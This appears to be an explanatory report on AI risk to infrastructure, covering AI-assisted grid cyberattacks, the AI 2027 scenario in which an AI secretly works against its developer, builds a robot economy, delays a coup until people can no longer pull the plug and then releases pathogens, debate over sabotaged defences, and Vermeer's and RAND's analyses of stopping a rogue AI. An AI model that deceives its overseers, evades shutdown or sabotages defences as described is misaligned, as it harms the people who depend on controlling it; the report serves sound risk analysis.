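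Defenders can use the same models. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist at Harvard, argues in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped* that AI will favour defenders in the long run, because they can fix the flaws it finds. He calls the period before then "kind of scary". That period may last longer for the grid than for most industries, because many operators lack staff and money, and even testing an upgrade can interrupt service.

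### Which attackers would gain

GovAI concludes that AI's effect on the risk from the most capable states is unclear. These states may already be able to carry out a $100 billion attack, but outside a war, the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to deter them. SaferAI makes a similar assumption in its model of an attack on a large part of the American grid. The attackers want to cause billions of dollars of damage during a crisis, but not so much that the United States would be certain to retaliate.

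*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that terrorists may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* warns that terrorist organisations and even individuals may become able to launch large attacks.

GovAI responds that an AI system able to give low-skilled people this much operational capacity would probably pose more serious risks in other areas, so its developer would have reason to restrict it long before anyone used it on a grid. This is a good argument against safeguards designed only for the $100 billion scenario, which GovAI considers a poor trigger for costly measures. But it offers little reassurance about the wider danger, because it implies that low-skilled attackers with such a system could do worse things than attack a grid.

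GovAI suggests that a $10 billion attack may be a more useful threshold. At the same cost per person-day, reaching it would take 70 million person-days without power, such as a week-long outage for 10 million people. That is less than three times the Iberian blackout but more than 1,000 times the outage caused by the 2015 attack on Ukraine. NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, also cost about $10 billion and may be the most expensive cyberattack in history. John Halstead, a researcher at GovAI, told Transformer that even very large cyberattacks usually cost only hundreds of millions of dollars.

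The Center for AI Safety goes much further, arguing that AI systems able to attack critical infrastructure on their own could be a superweapon, comparable in harm to nuclear weapons but easier to acquire. Nothing in the record of grid attacks so far supports that comparison. Even GovAI's week-long blackout, which no hacker has come close to causing, would be a national disaster rather than a global catastrophe. The claim is more plausible for repeated attacks on electricity, water and hospitals together, but nobody has shown that AI systems could sustain them.

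### How a hacked blackout differs from a pulse

| | Cyberattack | High-altitude pulse |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Depends on which companies the hackers reach and how far the failure spreads | Much of a continent, though the field is uneven and the blackout may be regional |
| Physical damage | Little damage to large grid equipment in Ukraine; more is possible in principle | Probable damage to electronics at many sites; experts dispute how many transformers would fail |
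| Repair | Hours in Ukraine, four days at the British plant | Days on EPRI's view of a protected grid, months or longer on its critics' view |
| Attribution | Often slow and uncertain | Usually quick, because satellites detect the missile launch |

A hacked grid should usually be easier to restart than one damaged by an electromagnetic pulse. Phones, vehicles and water pumps would still be in working order unless the hackers had attacked them too, and neighbouring regions could send help. But if the attack destroyed large transformers, the country would face the same long wait for replacements as after a damaging pulse.

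Hackers could keep interfering with the grid during recovery. An electromagnetic pulse ends within minutes, so engineers can then start repairs without further disruption from the same explosion. After a cyberattack, they may not know whether the hackers still have access and could cut the power again, so they have to check systems before trusting them. GovAI's scenario depends on this kind of sustained disruption.

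It is also much harder to prove who carried out a cyberattack. CISA added the US government's attribution of the 2015 attack to Russia in July 2021, more than five years after the blackout, although Russia had been suspected much earlier. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that AI may make attacks even harder to trace. If so, a state that would never use a nuclear weapon might risk a moderate cyberattack, hoping that its victim would be too unsure to retaliate. But an attack on dozens of companies would give investigators more evidence, and few states could have carried it out.

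## Biological weapons and pulses in scenarios of an AI out of control

A rogue AI could in principle attack people itself instead of helping someone else do it. Nobody has seen this happen, so writers have to invent scenarios, and they often have the AI kill people with a pathogen. Electromagnetic pulses appear mostly as a weapon that people might use against the AI.

### Why scenario writers choose a pathogen

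A pathogen kills people without directly damaging the machines an AI depends on. An AI runs on chips in data centres, which need electricity, cooling and spare parts. A nuclear war would destroy many of the power stations and factories that provide these, and electromagnetic pulses from the explosions might damage the chips too. A pathogen also spreads by itself, so an attacker would need far fewer machines than it would take to hunt down billions of people. Much of the work of designing a pathogen is intellectual, and scenario writers assume a superhuman AI would be very good at it.

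The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), in which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues tell a detailed story about the next few years of AI development. In the darker of its two endings, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps using an AI that its safety team suspects of working against it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. That AI secretly designs its successor to serve its own interests. In 2029 the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both governments trust.

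In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen pathogens in major cities. They infect almost everyone unnoticed, and when the AI activates them, most people die within hours. Drones then kill the survivors, such as people in bunkers and submarine crews. The drones matter to the plot because, according to RAND's study of extinction risk, a pathogen alone would have to kill more than 99% of people to cause extinction.

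Kokotajlo and his colleagues present this as one possible future. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people, but they say their forecast becomes much less certain after 2026. They compare guessing the strategy of an AI smarter than any human to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI to match human abilities in general, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

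### Running the machines without people

The scenario's most important assumption is that the AI can keep its hardware running after everyone is dead. Today people operate the power stations, mine the metals, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. If everyone died tomorrow, most data centres would probably lose power within days or weeks, so an AI that released a deadly pathogen before it could maintain its own hardware would destroy itself too. Vermeer, drawing on the extinction study he wrote with two colleagues, says an AI that threatened humanity's existence might need to be able to function without human maintainers, to control key systems in the physical world, and to have goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale.

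*AI 2027* deals with this by having the AI build a robot economy first. In 2028 it directs human workers to build factories in special economic zones, and by the end of that year the factories make a million robots a month. This economy could double about once a year by itself, and faster while it trades with people. If robot output also doubled once a year, the factories would make about 30 million more robots by mid-2030, or about one for every 260 people alive today. Factories around the world installed only about half a million industrial robots in 2024, so the story requires production to rise more than twentyfold in four years. The robots would also have to be much more versatile than today's.

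Kokotajlo and his colleagues defend this speed by comparing it with today's car factories, which produce about their own weight in cars in less than a year. They suggest that a fully robotic economy might reproduce itself as quickly if it had enough raw materials. But a robot economy would also have to make the steel, chips and machine tools that car factories get from outside, and chip factories are among the most complicated plants ever built.

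The need for robots also determines when the AI attacks. In late 2027 it could attempt an open coup, but it holds back because people could still "pull the plug". The story treats December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. The AI releases the pathogens two and a half years later, when the struggle for control is already over.

The AI also needs laboratories, a way to release the pathogens, and a dozen new diseases that work as planned the first time. The last is a serious difficulty if Montague is right that even a superintelligent AI could not calculate how a new organism would spread. Consensus-1 has years to prepare and may have many laboratories, but a realistic test on people could expose the plot.

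### Would defences improve too?

The most detailed objection to the pathogen comes from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) accepts the story's fast timeline for the sake of argument, though he expects slower progress. He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, which is hard to reconcile with a world that has cured cancer by 2029.

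Buterin expects that cleaner air, instant testing and stronger immune systems could together make airborne diseases 10 to 20 times less able to spread. He suggests a fourfold reduction from better air, a threefold reduction from people learning at once that they should isolate, and a reduction of 1.5 times from improving immunity in the nose and lungs. Multiplied together, these give

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

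Someone with measles infects about 15 other people on average if nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would lower that to about 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink. Buterin concludes that the measures would stop every existing airborne disease, but this is true only towards the top of his range. With a tenfold reduction, each measles case would still cause 1.5 new ones on average.

A designed pathogen could be harder to stop than measles, because the threefold reduction from isolation depends on tests that recognise the infection. Buterin proposes equipment that continuously reads genetic material in the environment and picks out unfamiliar viruses. He argues that if enough places had it, a disease could hardly reach the whole world unnoticed. He admits that his biological measures would not stop other weapons in the story, such as mosquito-sized killer drones, but he thinks those weapons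 could not produce such a sudden and complete victory.

Even imperfect defences could be useful. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it from attacking. This reasoning applies well to Consensus-1, which waits for years to make sure of winning. It would apply less well to an AI that expected people to shut it down soon, since such an AI would have little to gain by waiting.

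Buterin's argument also requires that the hostile AI does not run every country's security forces, cannot hack all the defences at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need to protect themselves. He thinks people can meet these conditions if they spread AI capabilities widely instead of relying on a single dominant system. "If the world's strongest AI can turn the world's forests and fields into factories", he writes, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

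Kokotajlo (2025) concedes part of this in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of the essay. He feels that events would be "a lot less... clean" than in the story and could look more like a messy war. He agrees that a friendly AI of similar ability could block any particular method of attack with careful preparation. But he expects that by then all the most capable AIs would be hostile. People would be relying on those AIs to design the filters and sensors, and the AIs could make sure that the important ones did not work. He fears that even if there were a friendly AI, it would lose if it were six months behind.

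Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the discussion, was more hopeful. He argued that a takeover that depends on new factories and robots takes years, so a six-month lag might not be fatal. He added that an AI that held back good ideas might be caught, because OpenBrain's staff could ask outside experts for their 50 best defensive ideas and check whether the AI had missed any. Kokotajlo doubted that a few suspicious employees could convince the rest, because a badly chosen set of projects looks much like the result of an honest difference of opinion.

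Others think the choice of weapon hardly matters. Abram Demski, another participant, argued that a superintelligent AI would probably find a better method than any people can think of. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* similarly replies to RAND's study that once people had permanently lost control, the AI would be in no hurry, and even low technology would be enough to kill a population that could not resist.

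These replies are reasonable if people have permanently lost control, but they make the argument depend on whether an AI could take control in the first place. Evidence for or against the pathogen plan would not settle that question. Demski's argument is also hard to test, because a critic who refutes one plan can always be told that the AI would have a better one. Buterin's objection is strongest against the quick, complete victory in *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo largely stops defending. The measures Buterin proposes would also help against natural pandemics and human attackers, so they could be worth paying for even if no AI ever goes rogue.

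### A weapon that damages machines

Unlike a biological weapon, an electromagnetic pulse damages electronics and seems not to harm people's bodies, which makes it an obvious candidate for a weapon against a rogue AI. In *How to kill a rogue AI* (Vox, 2026), Michael Vermeer says he decided to examine the idea because "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering how well they would work or how much harm they would do.

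Vermeer assumes an extreme emergency, in which an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens an imminent catastrophe. He looks only at technical options that could work globally and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. This excludes simpler local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. He considers exploding nuclear weapons in space and using E1, the fast part of the pulse, to destroy the electronics the AI depends on. He argues that this could work only under four conditions.

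The pulse would have to damage enough of the AI's hardware to stop it. Large data centres may shield their contents better than most buildings, and Vermeer thinks nobody could know the effect without setting off a real pulse. The explosions might instead stop the AI by blacking out the grid, but many data centres have backup generators that could keep them running until the fuel ran out.

The United States would also need enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. A single pulse can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak field. Vermeer estimates that the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, an area roughly the size of Iceland. The number of explosions is then

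detonations = area to cover ÷ 100,000 square kilometres

| Area to cover | Size in square kilometres | Detonations |
|---|---|---|
| Contiguous United States | About 8 million | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | About 150 |
| All of the world's land | 150 million | About 1,500 |

The first two results are Vermeer's, and the third extends his calculation. All three are rough, because he read the area off a chart by Savage and colleagues and because simple division leaves out the overlap needed to avoid gaps. By public estimates, the United States has about 1,700 deployed nuclear warheads, enough for the second row if they and their missiles were suitable. The third row would take nearly all of them.

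The explosions could not all happen at once, because each one disturbs the atmosphere that produces the pulse. Vermeer says the necessary delay is unknown. An AI that survived the first explosions could use the delay to move copies of itself or to strike back.

A pulse attack would need fewer weapons if officials knew which data centres the AI was using and aimed only at those. But they would then have less need for a pulse, because they could cut the electricity to those sites instead, which would do much less damage and would not risk a nuclear war.

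### Who would suffer more

Vermeer's third condition is that the attack harms the AI's plans more than humanity's efforts to survive. Puerto Rico got through its long blackout partly because the mainland sent supplies, but few places could send any after pulses around the world. If the AI then released a pathogen, hospitals and laboratories would have to respond without reliable power.

The AI might recover from a pulse faster than people would. Vermeer mentions that it might have shielded robots or be able to restore itself from backups. An AI that can survive without human maintainers, as the pathogen scenario requires, could probably repair some of the damage. An AI that still depends on people would be easier to cut off from electricity and parts, although it might be hiding on machines that people need for other purposes.

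The one argument for the pulse is that a disaster that left most people alive would be preferable to certain extinction. People would survive the pulse itself, and studies by Denkenberger and his colleagues suggest that they could in principle feed themselves even if industry stopped worldwide. But officials would have to be almost sure that the AI was about to kill everyone and that the pulse would stop it, and they are unlikely to be sure of either.

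The last condition is that other nuclear powers do not retaliate. The United States would be exploding nuclear weapons over other countries and crippling their infrastructure, which would look like the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer warns that even partner nations might respond in kind. The United States could explain its intentions first, but Russia and China would have to believe the explanation within minutes, possibly over networks that the AI had compromised. An agreement made years earlier would be more convincing, but the United States could then no longer carry out the plan alone.

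Vermeer concludes that the four conditions are extremely unlikely to all hold at once, especially if the effect has to be global, and that the pulse "may not be a viable technical option to counter rogue AI". He calls his analysis preliminary, and its least certain part is the number of explosions needed, but the conclusion does not depend heavily on that number. Even if 15 explosions were enough instead of 150, other governments would still see a nuclear attack, and nobody would know how many computers had survived.

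### Why one weapon might still black out a grid

An estimate of 50 to 100 explosions for the contiguous United States is consistent with warnings that a single weapon could disable much of the American grid, because a blackout only requires disabling enough equipment for the failure to spread. Stopping a widely copied AI would require the pulses to destroy nearly every computer it could use, including those inside buildings.

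A weaker field might be enough for that. Grid controls connect to long cables, which pick up much more of the pulse than a short wire in a computer. Even at half the benchmark field, EPRI expected trouble with relays at about 5% of line ends. Losing that many relays could contribute to a collapse across several states, while a rogue AI would barely slow down if it lost 5% of its computers.

E3, the slow part of the pulse, could also black out a region without damaging small electronics, as it did in some of EPRI's simulations. Vermeer leaves E3 out of his count and treats its effect on the grid mainly as collateral damage, though he suggests that later research could consider it as a way to cut off the AI's electricity. If E3 were counted, one explosion might affect a much larger area than his estimate implies. But a blackout would stop only an AI that relied on the public grid, and the AI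 in *AI 2027* has covered prairies and icecaps with its own solar panels.

His estimate therefore does not show that the grid is safe from one weapon. But even if one weapon caused a regional blackout, that would not show that a pulse could disable every computer on a continent.

### Shutting down the internet or using other AI systems

Vermeer compares the pulse with two alternatives. One is shutting down the internet, which could keep a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its existing copies. This would not involve nuclear weapons, but it would disrupt banking, public safety and the control of infrastructure.

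Shutting down the internet would also be very hard. It has no central switch, and many of the organisations that carry its traffic are outside the United States. The most manageable target might be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. But people use names mainly because numbers are hard to remember, and a capable AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the networks would be more thorough, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points, hundreds of undersea cables, and many private and satellite links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove it without the internet.

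The other option is to use specialised AI against the rogue system. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue system and delete it. It could run in dedicated data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to break into machines to get computing power. But a program independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself escape control, and strict limits on it might make it too weak to win.

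Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are highly speculative. He suggests that governments might use several methods together, with the pulse as a last resort, perhaps against an AI that also controls many robots. His main conclusions are that no existing tool is reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such an AI matters most.

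### What officials did in the Robot Insurgency exercise

Vermeer also co-wrote *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on how people might behave in such an emergency. It describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, the players took the roles of senior American national security officials advising the president. Of the 50 players across the four sessions, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

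In the first half, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

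The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict near Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly do both, and blaming the wrong one could be disastrous. Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

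In all four sessions the players wanted to attack the rogue AI once they knew about it, but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. This is evidence that experienced people may consider a pulse when they have no better plan, but it doesn't show that a pulse would work, since the players were brainstorming and the exercise did not simulate the result. They also had little time in two hours to examine the drawbacks that Vermeer described in his paper a few months later.

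The exercise has other limits. RAND wrote a scenario in which the AI had already spread widely, so the sessions provide no evidence of how likely that is. Most players were analysts, not officials, and people may choose differently when real lives are at stake. The attack also came through machines, not a pathogen, so the players never had to weigh a blackout against the need to keep hospitals and vaccine laboratories running.

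The players most often asked for things a government would have to prepare in advance. They wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, backup systems for essential services, and plans for shutting down particular machines without shutting down everything. They also wanted a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. Without a channel that both sides already trusted, an American president would have little chance of convincing Beijing that nuclear weapons exploding over China were aimed at the AI.
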